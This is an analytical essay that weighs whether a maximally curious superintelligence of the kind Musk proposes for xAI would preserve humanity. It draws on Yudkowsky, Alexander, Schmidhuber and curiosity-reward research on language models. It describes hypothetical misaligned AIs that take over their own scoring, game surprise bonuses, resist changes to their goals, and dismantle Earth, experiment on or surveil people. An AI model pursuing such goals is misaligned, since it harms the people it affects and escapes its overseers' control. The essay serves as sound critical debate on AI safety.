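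I find his general argument persuasive even without a proof, because the number of possible arrangements of matter is so large. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants on one planet. It would be a remarkable coincidence if they were also the best arrangement of matter for maximizing some unrelated quantity.

### Complex values and complex worlds

Yudkowsky argues in *Complexity of value* that an AI which had to act well without further human guidance would need a great deal of information about what to value, more than a short rule could contain. But even if human values are complex, it doesn't follow that the future they favour must be complex too, or that an AI which maximized complexity would at least be heading in the right direction.

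Wei Dai, who has written on decision theory and AI, pointed out that this doesn't follow. Suppose an alien has all the values of a typical human plus one more. Above all, it wants to fill the universe with "orgasmium", matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. While that is out of reach, the alien behaves much like anyone else. If it passed its values to a superintelligence, the universe would become very simple, even though the alien's values are slightly more complex than ours.

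Dai thinks humans could be in a similar position. Most of what people want doesn't scale with resources, because a person can use only so many dinners or friends. If only a few human desires do scale, those few would shape most of the future. Dai is not sure that this is so, and he notes that the argument assumes values simply add up, whereas some desires that don't scale might affect how much the others are worth.

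A complicated future would also not be evidence that the AI behind it had complicated values, let alone human ones. A simple rule can produce a complicated world, as rule 54 does. Evolution produced orchids and whales by favouring whatever leaves the most descendants.

If an AI's measure of complexity is short and computable, a world that scores highest on it can have a short description. In principle, a program could list every possible arrangement of the available matter, score each one, and print the first with the highest score. That program needs only the measure, the amount of matter and the laws that limit the arrangements, so its output has low Kolmogorov complexity, however intricate it looks. The program would take far too long to run, but it shows how little such a world needs to depend on human history. Bennett calls many details of a genome "frozen accidents", because evolution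 could just as well have settled on others. Human languages and cities are also full of such accidents, and there is no particular reason for the program's output to include them. Other arrangements might tie for the highest score, and some of those could contain people, but a complexity maximizer would have no reason to prefer them.

### Could a broader measure do better?

A defender of complexity could reply that this shows only that single measures are too narrow. People value many kinds of complexity at many scales. A city, for example, has cells, brains, families, institutions and a history, and noise has none of these. A measure that combined these kinds and scales of complexity might track what people care about much more closely.

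*Complexity based moral values*, a forum essay, makes a rough case that human moral intuitions already value complexity. Its author finds pleasure from a wire and a battery repellent because it is so simple, but objects much less to pleasure that comes through rich experiences and a complicated brain. The author also suggests that two copies of a person who diverged a few minutes ago together matter less than two strangers. Valuing complexity would explain this, because once the first copy has been described, describing the second takes only a few more bits.

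Suppose a designer accepts this and gives an AI a broader goal. The world must be deep and have high apparent complexity at every scale, from bacteria to continents. Its distant parts must also share a lot of information, so that describing them together takes far fewer bits than describing them separately. Bennett takes this last property seriously because living things have so much of it. Two cells from opposite ends of an animal have the same genome, with the same chance features, so he estimates that they share a hundred million bits or more, while opposite ends of a crystal share only a few.

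He rejects it as a definition of complexity because it is too easy to produce. If we smash a piece of glass, the broken surfaces match each other in minute detail. If we copy random DNA many times and stir the copies together, any two spoonfuls share a huge amount of meaningless information.

Another of Bennett's examples can satisfy most of the broader goal at once. Let r be a million coin flips, and let x be the million-bit output of a short program that takes an extremely long time to run. Make a third string, y, by copying r and flipping every bit where x has a 1. Both r and y look like noise and can't be compressed. But anyone with r and the short program can work out y, so the two strings share nearly a million bits of information. Bennett notes that the pair is also deep, because comparing r with y recovers x. An AI could make such a pair as large as it liked, print both strings in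 blocks of every size so that they survived any amount of blurring, and put them on opposite sides of the planet. These two enormous pictures of static would score well on every part of the goal.

The designer could add another condition to rule this out, and then another when the AI found a way around that one. Astral Codex Ten suggests that most formal definitions of curiosity probably have a "superstimulus", something boring to people that scores higher than anything they find interesting, and the same seems likely for complexity. The designer might eventually find a measure that ranks a thriving city above everything anyone has thought of, but they would do so by repeatedly checking the measure against their own judgement, which is an indirect way of writing down human values. They would also have checked only the worlds that humans could think of, and a superintelligence would search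 many more.

Low complexity might still be useful as a warning sign. If an AI planned to turn the galaxy into one endlessly repeated pattern, most people would want to know why before letting it go ahead, though by Dai's argument even this plan could conceivably be right. A high complexity score is much less informative, as the two pictures of static show.

One reader of the forum essay compares complexity in morality to consistency in belief. True beliefs are consistent with each other, but if you aim only for consistency, you may change a true belief to fit a false one. Likewise, people who want many different things will tend to build a complicated world, but an AI that wants only complexity can build one without giving anybody what they want.

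## Would a maximally curious superintelligence keep humans, and for how long?

A complexity maximizer has no particular use for living people. A curious AI does, because it can learn from them, and Musk expects this to protect humanity. But an AI could want to learn from people without wanting to keep them alive or let them prosper. Musk's conclusion needs five premises:

1. The AI can learn something from humans.
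2. It can't learn more by putting the resources that keep humans alive to some other use.
3. It can't learn the same things more cheaply from a record or a simulation.
4. Premises 2 and 3 stay true indefinitely.
5. The AI learns most from humans who are free and living well.

If premise 2, 3 or 4 fails, curiosity either never gives the AI a reason to keep humans alive or stops giving it one at some point. If only premise 5 fails, humans survive, but perhaps in a condition they would hate.

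Few people dispute the first premise, that a curious AI would find humans interesting. In a 2017 interview with The Hindu, *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us*, Schmidhuber said that AIs would be "super interested in us" for as long as they didn't understand life and civilization. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, questions which part of us they would find interesting. If the most complex and unpredictable thing about people turned out to be how their fingerprints form, while their food culture followed predictably from a few taste receptors, the AI might grow a trillion human fingers in vats and feed living people nutrient sludge.

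### Rocks, robots and people

Patel challenged the second premise when he interviewed Musk in February 2026. He asked whether humans are the most interesting collection of atoms, and Musk answered that they are "more interesting than rocks". Patel replied that humans are still less interesting than whatever the AI could turn them into.

Musk's answer would be enough only if the AI had to choose between people and rocks. Suppose it could learn one unit a year from some quantity of matter by leaving it as rock, 1,000 units by using it to support people, and a million units by building a machine that nobody has thought of yet. A maximizer would build the machine, even though people would be a thousand times more interesting than rocks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes this criticism in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, where he says Musk has to think about maximization and not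 just compare humanity with trivial alternatives.

Musk's better argument was that using humans as raw material would give the AI only a few more identical robots, while it would lose everything it could still learn from people. He is right that the amount of material is trivial. All living human bodies weigh roughly half a billion tonnes, which is less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass. Keeping people alive would restrict the AI more than giving up that material. People need farmland, breathable air and a tolerable climate, so the AI would have to leave much of the planet's surface alone.

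The robots also don't have to be identical. Patel pointed out that the AI could make a million varieties, and Mowshowitz asks why an AI that cared about variety wouldn't make its AIs different from each other. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about minds in general in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, a page on their book's website. They accept that a superintelligence might build other minds to study, but they think that for almost any set of values, the most fascinating minds it could build would not be human. They reason, much as Tegmark does, that with so many possibilities, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the best one were us.

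This is convincing if the AI builds only its favourite thing. Patel suggested that it might instead keep humans on Earth while its many kinds of robots got their own star systems. A curious AI has some reason to spread its effort like this, because it usually learns less from a second copy of an experiment than from the first. A paperclip maximizer has no such reason, since the billionth paperclip counts for as much as the first. Humans would therefore only have to be interesting enough to justify the resources needed to keep them, even if other things were more interesting.

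Musk says that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to know where humanity will go. Mowshowitz also objects that this question is easiest to answer if the answer is "nowhere". Ending human history, like emptying the solar system, would suit an AI that wanted to predict everything, but not a knowledge seeker. It is unclear from Musk's wording which kind of AI he means.

### A hole in the Dyson sphere

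People who expect a superintelligence to leave humanity alone often point out how little sunlight the Earth receives. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, puts the Earth's share of the Sun's output at 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one part in 2.2 billion. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) could leave a gap that lets sunlight reach the Earth and lose only that fraction of the Sun's energy.

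Yudkowsky answers with an analogy to the French billionaire Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion. The same share of his fortune is about $77, but he won't send you $77 just because he would hardly miss it. He could spend the money on an expensive cookie, but Yudkowsky says that whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to, and very little on the size of his fortune.

The analogy is aimed at people who expect mercy from an AI that has no interest in humans. A curious AI does have an interest in them, so the analogy doesn't refute Musk, and the small share of sunlight that the Earth uses helps his case. The Sun's whole output could power about 2.2 billion projects that each used as much sunlight as the Earth receives. If returns diminish quickly enough on each project, humanity needs only to be among the best 2.2 billion for the AI to keep it. Patel's million varieties of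 robot, at one project each, would take up less than a thousandth of those places.

Nobody knows whether a planet of humans would rank high enough among a superintelligence's possible experiments to be kept. Yudkowsky notes that there are far more possible things to spend $77 on than Bernard Arnault could ever afford. Similarly, a superintelligence could presumably think of many billions of experiments, far more than it could ever run.

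The AI could also keep humans without keeping the Earth as it is. Yudkowsky calculates that a human body runs on 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would keep all of humanity alive. That is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing food and recycling air would take more, but an AI that wanted to save energy could still house people on far less energy than the Earth receives. The less energy this takes, the weaker the AI's reason to keep oceans and forests for them.

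The AI would start on Earth, not with a Dyson sphere, and the nearest metal, electricity and factories would be ones people already use. Humans would then hold a large share of the resources it could reach, so this is when its expansion would conflict most directly with their needs. It is also when the AI would have the most left to learn from them, which counts in Musk's favour.

Another hope is that humans could trade with the AI for their sunlight. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but Yudkowsky points out that this assumes both countries will go on existing. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but the work didn't always cover the cost of their hay, and many were slaughtered. Arnault will buy your cookie for $77 only if he values it at more than that and can't get one for less elsewhere. Humans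 would be selling the AI new information, which it might be able to get from a simulation using fewer resources.

### Records and simulations

Alexander doubts that leaving human society intact is an efficient way to study it. He suggests in Astral Codex Ten that the AI might dissect a few thousand people, learn the basic principles, and then simulate people in contrived situations. If crude simulations took fewer resources, it might use those instead, like the ones in the game SimCity, where citizens are little more than a set of preferences about traffic. He doesn't know whether the simulated people would be conscious, and he says the AI wouldn't care.

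Alexander himself predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, vaporize the originals as an inconvenience, and run many crude simulations and perhaps a few detailed ones. It would then simulate a trillion minds only loosely like ours. Finally, it would lose interest in minds and take the Earth apart to build a very big particle accelerator. Alexander is partly joking, but the order makes sense for a curious agent, which switches whenever it finds a source that yields more information or takes fewer resources to study.

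Curious agents that prefer simple, undemanding experiments already exist on a very small scale. *Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time Through Self-Invented Experiments* (Herrmann, Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2022) describes artificial scientists that invent their own experiments and favour the simplest, least demanding ones that still have surprising outcomes. Once those experiments become boring, the agents have to look further. In one setting, the experiments are thought experiments that run entirely inside small neural networks. The work does not involve people or a superintelligence, but an agent with the same bias would not maintain a living planet to answer a question it could settle by calculation.

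The information that Musk expects the AI to lose can be divided into what humans have been so far and what they would do next, which helps in judging how well a substitute would work.

A small record could preserve the first part. Schmidhuber estimates that a lifetime of memory takes about 3 × 10¹⁴ bits, so the memories of 8 billion people would take about 2.4 × 10²⁴ bits. If the AI could store one bit in a thousand carbon atoms, the whole record would weigh about 50 kilograms. This assumes that the AI could read the memories out of people's brains.

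Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI is more likely to keep a record of humans than a living museum of them, though they think it very unlikely that an AI would care about its history at all. It might preserve human brains in something like amber, or keep a file of how our atoms were arranged. The most plausible way they know of for humanity to live on, which they don't consider a happy ending, is that the AI's probes eventually meet distant aliens, who buy a copy of the record and run the people in it for their own purposes.

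The best argument for Musk's view is that a record of humanity can't show what humans would have done next. Some processes seem to have no shortcut. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out what certain simple programs do after a million steps is to run them for a million steps. If human history is like that, even a superintelligence would have to let it happen to see how it turned out.

But the AI could simulate history on a computer. A sufficiently detailed simulation also goes through every step, and the AI could start a thousand of them from the same scan, changing one thing in each. So the third premise depends partly on whether a living person uses less energy than a faithful simulation. Schmidhuber, making fun of *The Matrix*, where machines farm humans for energy, told The Hindu that a brain produces about 30 watts and that keeping the rest of the human alive takes much more.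 A superintelligence would have a good reason to keep the original if simulating one person faithfully took a thousand watts, but not if it took one, and nobody knows which figure is closer.

The simulation would also make mistakes about particular people. Small errors in the scan would grow, and after a few years a simulated election or love affair might end differently from the real one. Whether this matters depends on what the AI's designers count as knowledge, as in the example of the shuffled deck of cards. An AI that wants to know the general laws of human behaviour could study any realistic population, but it would need the real humanity to find out what will actually become of it. Musk's question about where humanity will go is about that actual future, so a designer who took his argument seriously would have to make sure the AI cared about such details. But then the AI would probably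 care about the details of everything else too, including what it could make out of the Earth.

To hold the AI's attention, people would have to be hard to predict and also keep teaching it something. Unpredictability alone wouldn't be enough either, as the noisy television example shows.

Another argument that the AI would keep humans is that an untouched civilization is rare data. Any society the AI designed would reflect its own choices, whereas ours developed without it. If the AI wanted to know how intelligence arises by itself, perhaps to predict what it would find around other stars, our civilization would be the only example at hand, and the AI could not restore it after interfering. A patient knowledge seeker would also put off destructive experiments until it had learned what it could from the intact civilization.

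This is a reason for caution, but only for a time and only toward some people. Humans who have just built a superintelligence, and know it, are no longer an untouched civilization. The AI could go on observing them from hiding, but it would be observing a society it had already changed. And a scientist who wants an undisturbed comparison group doesn't have to leave everyone undisturbed. Alexander imagines the AI letting half of humanity flourish while the other half suffers as a control group.

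### How long the interest lasts

Schmidhuber doesn't expect superintelligent AIs to stay interested in humans. On the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Juergen Schmidhuber*, he said that AIs will at first be fascinated by life and by their own origins in our civilization, and will want to understand them completely. He expects their interest to fade once they do, as with anybody who "loses interest in things he understands". He told The Hindu that in the long run they will be much more interested in others of their kind. In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, Schmidhuber (2024) again predicted that AI scientists would be very interested in how they emerged from civilization, and compared them to human scientists, who are interested in their own origins. He hasn't said how many years the fascination would last.

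He isn't worried about what happens afterwards, because he expects the AIs to emigrate to space and have very little to do with humans. They would go for the sunlight, which he estimates is a billion times more plentiful there than on Earth. In *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with the consulting firm BCG, he says that people are smarter than ants but don't set out to kill them, and that all the ants on the planet still weigh about as much as all the humans.

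Musk thinks humans will be safe because the AI finds them interesting, while Schmidhuber thinks they will be safe even though it will eventually lose interest in them. But ants survive because they are numerous and breed quickly, and because people have no use for most of the places where they live. Builders don't check a site for anthills, and Schmidhuber told The Hindu that humans have accidentally exterminated many species. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he also predicted AIs with many different goals, often conflicting with each other and at least partly with human goals. Physics and the supply of resources would determine which goals spread, and the survivors would define afterwards which values were good. That prediction is hard to reconcile with his reassurance that humans will be safe.

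A simple model shows what the disagreement depends on. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Let c be the amount the AI could learn in a year if it took the resources that support humans and put them to their best alternative use. That is the yearly cost of keeping humans. Suppose that humans yield 1,000 times as much information as this in the first year, and that the yield halves every 50 years as the AI comes to understand them:

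yield after t years = 1,000c · 2^(−t/50).

Keeping humans stops paying when the yield falls to c, which happens after

t = 50 · log₂ 1,000 ≈ 498 years.

By then the AI has learned 99.9% of what it would ever have learned from them. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Years until keeping humans stops paying |
| --- | --- |
| Original model | 498 |
| Humans start at 1,000,000 times their cost | 997 |
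| The yield halves every 10 years | 100 |
| The yield halves every 500 years | 4,983 |
| The best alternative doubles in value every 50 years | 249 |
| A simulation supplies 90% of the information almost free | 332 |
| A simulation supplies 99.95% of it almost free | 0 |
| Humans also produce a steady 0.9c of new information each year | 664 |
| Humans also produce a steady 1.1c of new information each year | never stops |

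Musk's comparison of Earth with Mars concerns how interesting humans are now, which has surprisingly little effect on how long the AI keeps them. Making them a thousand times more interesting at the start adds only 500 years. How quickly the AI learns about them and the new information they keep producing matter far more. The AI keeps humans forever if that new information is worth slightly more than the resources needed to keep them, but only for a few centuries if it is worth slightly less.

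The supply of novelty might stay high, because people keep writing songs and founding religions, and each generation reacts to the one before instead of repeating it. Herrmann and Schmidhuber allow that living things may have new patterns at every level. But the novelty has to be new to the AI, and a mathematician's theorem wouldn't be new to a superintelligence that proved it two centuries earlier. The human achievements that people value most, such as science and technology, would probably stop surprising it first. That would leave gossip, fashion, accidents and art, and it might learn to predict the general patterns in those too.

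The value of the best alternative can rise or fall. Alexander suggests that after a thousand years of studying human flourishing, an AI might start to find sentient lizard-people more interesting, and they could live on the same planet and use the same sunlight. Humans could then be replaced even if they never stopped producing new information. But an AI that had worked out physics and surveyed every planet within reach would be running short of alternatives, so c would fall and humans might be worth keeping again. That would not help people who had already died. An AI that expected this change could also store a description of humans and rebuild them later, which would use fewer resources than keeping them alive in the meantime.

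The model also leaves out the possibility that the AI keeps only some people. A random sample of 10,000 is enough to estimate what share of humanity holds some opinion to within about one percentage point, and questioning the remaining billions would add very little. The AI might keep more people than that, because 10,000 are too few to study cities, markets and wars. But it would have no reason to keep an additional person if it could learn more by using the resources needed to support them for something else. That could be true of most people long before year 498, even while humanity as a whole still taught the AI more than it could learn by using all those resources elsewhere.

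### Protected like chimpanzees

Patel also said that humans are trying to understand the universe but aren't trying to expand the territory of chimpanzees. Musk replied that humans have made protected zones for chimpanzees and have chosen not to exterminate them, though they could. Patel asked whether that was the best humans could hope for. Musk said that Grok, with the right values, would care about expanding human civilization. That is a further value, which doesn't follow from curiosity.

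Musk had used the same animals as a warning in an earlier Axios interview, *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines*. He said that when humans became much smarter than the other primates, they pushed them all "into a very small habitat". The two descriptions are compatible, since people can set aside protected zones for an animal after taking much of its land.

The comparison is also weaker evidence about a curious AI than Musk suggests, because people who protect chimpanzees usually care about them. Scientists' curiosity about chimpanzees also led them to keep many in laboratory cages. Animals that people study but don't much care about would be better evidence of what curiosity does without affection. Alexander's example is the rat. Scientists have occasionally built colonies of extremely happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen. Once they had their results, they went back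 to experiments such as measuring how long a rat struggles before it drowns.

Whether humans survive is therefore a separate question from whether they are free or live well. The answers to all three could differ greatly depending on how a curious AI treats people.

| What the AI does | Do people survive? | Are they free? | Do they live well? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watches an undisturbed reserve | yes, while it pays | inside the reserve | only as well as they manage without help |
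| Runs experiments on society | some of them | no | some, if the experiment requires it |
| Keeps people in tanks | yes | no | almost certainly not |
| Runs simulations of people | only if a simulated person counts | no | only if the simulation requires it |
| Stores a record | no | no | no |
| Loses interest and leaves | perhaps | yes | as well as they manage on what is left |

Musk told Patel that he wants to make sure humans are "along for the ride", a goal that covers little beyond survival. When Patel suggested that this made Musk a doomer whose AI keeps people around because they're interesting, Musk said he was just trying to be realistic.

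The undisturbed reserve is the best outcome in the table that relies on curiosity, but an AI that wanted to see how history would go without it could not cure diseases or stop wars, because that would spoil the data. Musk has said he wants an age with no shortage of goods or services, and Alexander asks why a maximally curious AI would provide one. It might do so as an experiment, but it would have equally good reasons to experiment with famine.

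If the AI interferes, it will look for the treatment that teaches it most, which is unlikely to be the one that makes people happiest. Mowshowitz asks whether people would enjoy living in a world that an AI had optimized to make them as interesting as possible. Yudkowsky and Soares think that if an AI found something like humans the most fascinating thing possible, the outcome would probably be horrible. They may be too confident, since we don't know what a superintelligence would find instructive, and happy people may be as informative as miserable ones. But then the AI would be indifferent between the two, and would presumably want some of each.

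Human freedom and welfare look doubtful even in Musk's favourite good outcome, the future in the *Culture* novels. Mowshowitz considers that future fairly dystopian by Musk's own standards, because almost no human's life makes a difference to anything, and humans reliably choose to die before they are very old. He also doubts that it would be stable.

A designer could try to protect freedom directly by adding a rule. In *Godseed*, Özkural (2014) considers it very improbable that a misprogrammed AI would destroy the world, but warns that seemingly benevolent goals may carry significant risk. The goals he examines include "maximize wisdom", and one of his remedies is a universal constraint such as non-interference. Such a rule might protect people even from an AI that found them dull. But the rule would provide all the protection, and the AI's curiosity would give it a reason to look for exceptions.

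Curiosity would give a superintelligence some reason to leave people free, since free people probably do more surprising things than prisoners. It might let them govern themselves and move wherever they liked. But it would have to make at least one exception, because people who could do anything could build a second superintelligence with a different goal, which might want to take over the first one's laboratories. The first would have good reason to forbid this and to watch everyone closely enough to be sure they obeyed.

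## Can training give an AI curiosity as its final goal?

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander makes two objections to Musk's plan for a curious superintelligence, one of which is that xAI couldn't build one even if it wanted to. He recalls that around 2010 people debated which long-term goal to give an AI as if a programmer could save the goal in a text file for the rest of the program to consult. Modern AIs have no such file, because developers train them, and training affects their goals only indirectly.

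### One reward, many goals

Much of this training is reinforcement learning. The AI acts, a person or a program scores what it did, and the training software adjusts the AI's network so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Because the score depends only on behaviour, two goals that lead to the same actions in every training situation get the same reward, so the reward can't favour one over the other. Which goal the AI ends up with then depends on something the trainers don't control, perhaps which one is easier for the network to represent.

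Alexander imagines trainers who reward an AI for every action that looks curious and punish it for every action that doesn't. The AI uncovers hidden Mayan cities in Guatemala, sends probes to the icy moons of Neptune and passes every test of curiosity. Several goals would produce this behavior. Two of Alexander's examples are in the second and third rows of the table.

| What the AI has come to want | What it might do once nobody can stop it |
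| --- | --- |
| To keep learning new things | Look for whatever teaches it most, with or without people |
| To know every fact about the solar system | Empty the solar system, so that no fact is in doubt |
| To learn about things that already exist | Stop people from having children |
| To get high scores for curiosity | Take over the scoring |

The ban on children follows from a fairly natural kind of curiosity, odd as it sounds. An AI that is curious only about existing things has no interest in what unborn children would do, and each birth would complicate the world it is trying to understand.

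Trainers could test for any of these goals, but only once they had thought of it. For example, they might ask the AI to plan for a growing city and see whether it tried to limit births. Some differences between the goals, however, appear only when an AI is powerful enough to empty a solar system, a situation that is hard to simulate convincingly.

Alexander says this problem is no worse for xAI than for anyone else. An AI trained to be kind or obedient could also acquire a goal that only resembles the intended one. But he speculates that the goals closest to good curiosity are unusually bad, since an AI that got curiosity slightly wrong might want to vivisect people.

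### Do capable minds become curious anyway?

Training would matter less if intelligence brought curiosity with it, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that it doesn't. They agree that an agent that never investigated anything would do badly. But they say an agent can investigate because it has calculated the value of the information, rather than out of curiosity, as a paperclip maximizer does when it surveys a deposit before choosing where to mine.

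One of their examples is an AI that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and can't work out the best recipe without trying some. Suppose its best recipe so far scores 10 points per cake. An untried recipe scores 5 on average, and one in a hundred scores 11. Trying a new recipe then costs the AI about 5 points. If it has N cakes left to eat, the chance of finding a better recipe is worth about

0.01 × (11 − 10) × N = N/100 points.

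With a million cakes left to bake, the AI gives up 5 points on a trial for an expected gain of 10,000, so it experiments. With fewer than 500 left, it doesn't. It also stops when improvements become rare enough. If only one untried recipe in a million is better, the expected gain from a trial is 1 point even with a million cakes left. That is less than the 5 points it would give up, so the AI goes back to the recipe it knows.

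Yudkowsky and Soares imagine this AI spending a million years and a whole galaxy trying every plausible kind of cheesecake. It then turns the rest of a billion galaxies into the best kind and eats that forever. It knows that a human would find this boring, but it doesn't care.

This kind of calculation can also cover discoveries that nobody could have predicted. A curious person might poke at an odd patch of dirt for no particular reason and find buried treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a mind without curiosity could notice how often such pokes had paid off and investigate odd patches whenever doing so took little effort. It might choose what to investigate better than people do, because human curiosity is older than science. For example, students often find the mathematics of lightning duller than stories about Thor, though the mathematics is far more useful.

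Such a mind would have no reason to make itself curious. Yudkowsky and Soares compare doing so to a chess grandmaster trying to become sentimentally attached to pawns. A good player already protects a pawn when that helps to win, so affection for pawns would only get in the way.

Yudkowsky had made a related argument in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), which lists boredom, sympathy and consciousness as the human qualities whose loss would remove most of the future's value. Boredom presumably evolved because it made our ancestors explore, but people now want novelty for its own sake. A paperclip maximizer wouldn't, so it would search for better ways to make paperclips only while searching helped it make more of them, and then use the best one over and over.

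The essay also raises the difficulty that rewarding an AI for seeking novelty would not settle what the AI counts as new. A person wouldn't find a level of Super Mario Brothers new because a few pixels had changed colour, but an alien with a finer sense of difference might find every such version fresh and play that level forever. People don't agree on what counts as new either. One commenter on the essay points out that some players enjoy Mario Kart thousands of times, while others need the latest Final Fantasy.

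The opposing view is that any strong learner needs a drive to explore. An agent with limited time can't calculate the value of every possible observation, especially when it knows too little to estimate well. Schmidhuber recommended building curiosity in partly for this reason. *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* adds that seeking information is so basic to learning that animals may have come to value it for its own sake, through evolution or development. If so, the same could happen to an AI trained on tasks where exploring helps. A defender of this view could also doubt that an agent spreading through a galaxy would ever run out of things worth investigating.

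The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that language models may end up valuing some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did. They think pure calculation is the most likely outcome for a superintelligence, though not certain, and are more confident that it won't have the human kind of curiosity. The opposing argument gives a good reason to expect capable AIs to explore, and a weaker reason to expect some of them to value exploring for its own sake. But it gives trainers no way to choose which kind of exploring the AI will value.

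Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that an AI that started out with a curiosity drive might replace it with a more efficient calculation. This could happen if the AI had the drive without endorsing it, just as someone can crave sugar and be glad to lose the craving. In another of their examples, an AI that wants only titanium cubes refuses to become an AI that wants happiness, because there would then be fewer cubes. An AI that valued discovery should refuse to give up its curiosity for the same reason. To get the AI that Musk describes, xAI would have to train it to endorse its curiosity as well as to have the impulse.

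### Curiosity bonuses for language models

Researchers already train language models with rewards that they call curiosity. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, used one to train a model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Models trained this way often settle too early on one kind of solution. The researchers therefore added a bonus for solutions that the model itself considered unlikely:

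total reward = r + ω · min(|r|/κ, α · B).

Here r is the usual reward for the answer, and B is the model's average surprise at each word or part of a word in its own solution, measured as log(1/p). The number α scales the surprise, κ limits the bonus to a fraction of r, and ω is a weight that the researchers can reduce during training. If r is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, with κ = 2 and ω = 1, the total reward is at most 1.5 for a right answer and at most −0.5 for a wrong one.

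Without the limit, the model could earn a large bonus by writing improbable nonsense, much as an agent rewarded for surprise can get stuck in front of a noisy television. Within the limit, the bonus has the useful side effect of making training most discourage the wrong answers the model was most confident about, because those receive the smallest bonus.

The model averaged 48.2% across four sets of mathematics problems with ordinary training and 50.6% with the bonus. The gain depended on how the researchers withdrew the bonus.

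| Curiosity bonus | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 48.2% |
| Never reduced | 48.2% |
| Reduced steadily | 48.7% |
| Reduced along a cosine curve | 49.7% |
| Kept high, then removed abruptly | 50.6% |

A model that kept its bonus to the end did no better on average than one that never had it. Dai and colleagues also tried a different bonus, in which several estimators predict how well an unfinished solution will turn out and the model gets a larger bonus where they disagree. With 16 estimators, this raised the average from 46.5% to 48.6%. The estimators disagreed less as similar solutions recurred, so this bonus faded partly by itself.

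Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, rewarded a model for useful searches. To find out where the band behind the album *Love Bites* formed, for example, the model first has to find that the band is Buzzcocks and then that Buzzcocks formed in Bolton. The researchers sample the model's answers with and without the text it has found, group answers that mean the same thing, and calculate

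gain = log p(right answer with the text) − log p(right answer without it).

If a search raises the probability of the right answer from 10% to 40%, the gain is log 4, or 2 bits. The total reward is 1 for a correct final answer, plus the average gain per search multiplied by a weight λ. On seven sets of questions, a model with 3 billion parameters averaged 29.9% with λ = 0 and did better with every higher weight tested, including 34.6% at λ = 0.6, 30.4% at 0.8 and 32.0% at 1. The scores rise and fall unevenly as λ increases, so which weight scored best may be partly luck.

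Hu and colleagues chose not to train on ordinary information gain, which measures how much the model's uncertainty falls, because a model can score well on it by becoming confident in a wrong answer. Their version avoids this problem by using an answer key. That works for questions with known answers, such as those about punk bands, but nobody has an answer key for what a superintelligence would discover.

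Other designs measure novelty differently. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) rewards solution steps to which the model gave a low probability, with a penalty to stop a few very improbable words from dominating the score. *ExTra* (2026) turns each solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and rewards solutions whose lists are far apart. Dai and colleagues had tried sorting lists of this kind into cells and rewarding the model for reaching rarely visited ones, but most solutions landed in the same few cells.

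These bonuses exist to improve a model's reasoning. The results show that some curiosity in training can produce a model that solves more problems, but not that the model has learning as a goal. Someone could test for that goal by offering the trained model a fact that was of no use for any task and seeing what it would give up to get it. Even a model that gave up a lot might have a different goal, such as behaving as its trainers would expect.

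### What xAI trains and tests

xAI's latest risk framework, which took effect on 30 June 2026, describes the company's mission in terms of "maximally truth-seeking and helpful AI" (xAI, 2026). Its account of risks and safeguards covers training against deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but doesn't mention curiosity. If xAI were training Grok to be curious above all, one might expect its safety documents to discuss the risks of that goal. xAI wants its models "to comply with their training". Loss of control, as xAI uses the term, includes any situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

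xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026) describes similarly practical training. xAI first trained Grok 4.6 to predict text, then used reinforcement learning with human and synthetic reward signals. The tasks included office work, coding, web development and computer-aided design. xAI tested the model for these skills, for hazards such as cyberattacks, and for honesty and sycophancy, but the card lists no test of curiosity.

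Alexander expected this difficulty in 2023. Companies can sell an AI that follows orders, so they get years of practice at making weak AIs obey before they have to control a strong one. He couldn't see how a maximally curious AI would help with office work, and thought xAI would therefore get less practice with the goal it most needed to get right. xAI's model card describes a commercial assistant trained in much the same way as its competitors. xAI may still be working on curiosity elsewhere, since a model card isn't a complete record of a company's research.

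xAI does test for honesty, which is closer to truth-seeking, but its early standard was low. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without publishing any safety tests, as Fortune (2025) reported. A risk framework followed in August. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes its condition for releasing a model, a dishonesty rate below one in two on a test called MASK, and objects that the test has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, according to a postscript to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. xAI argued that this was not a serious concern because it expected people to use the model for coding and not as a general assistant. In the 2026 framework's discussion of loss of control, xAI still promises tests of model behaviour but gives no such threshold.

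### Sixteen hours in July 2025

xAI has also tried to make Grok truth-seeking by telling it to be. A system prompt is a set of instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's message. xAI began publishing Grok's in May 2025, after someone changed one without authorization, as Neowin reported, and SpaceXAI still has a public collection of them. One prompt from that May, quoted by TechYes, told Grok to be extremely skeptical and to stick to its "core beliefs of truth-seeking and neutrality".

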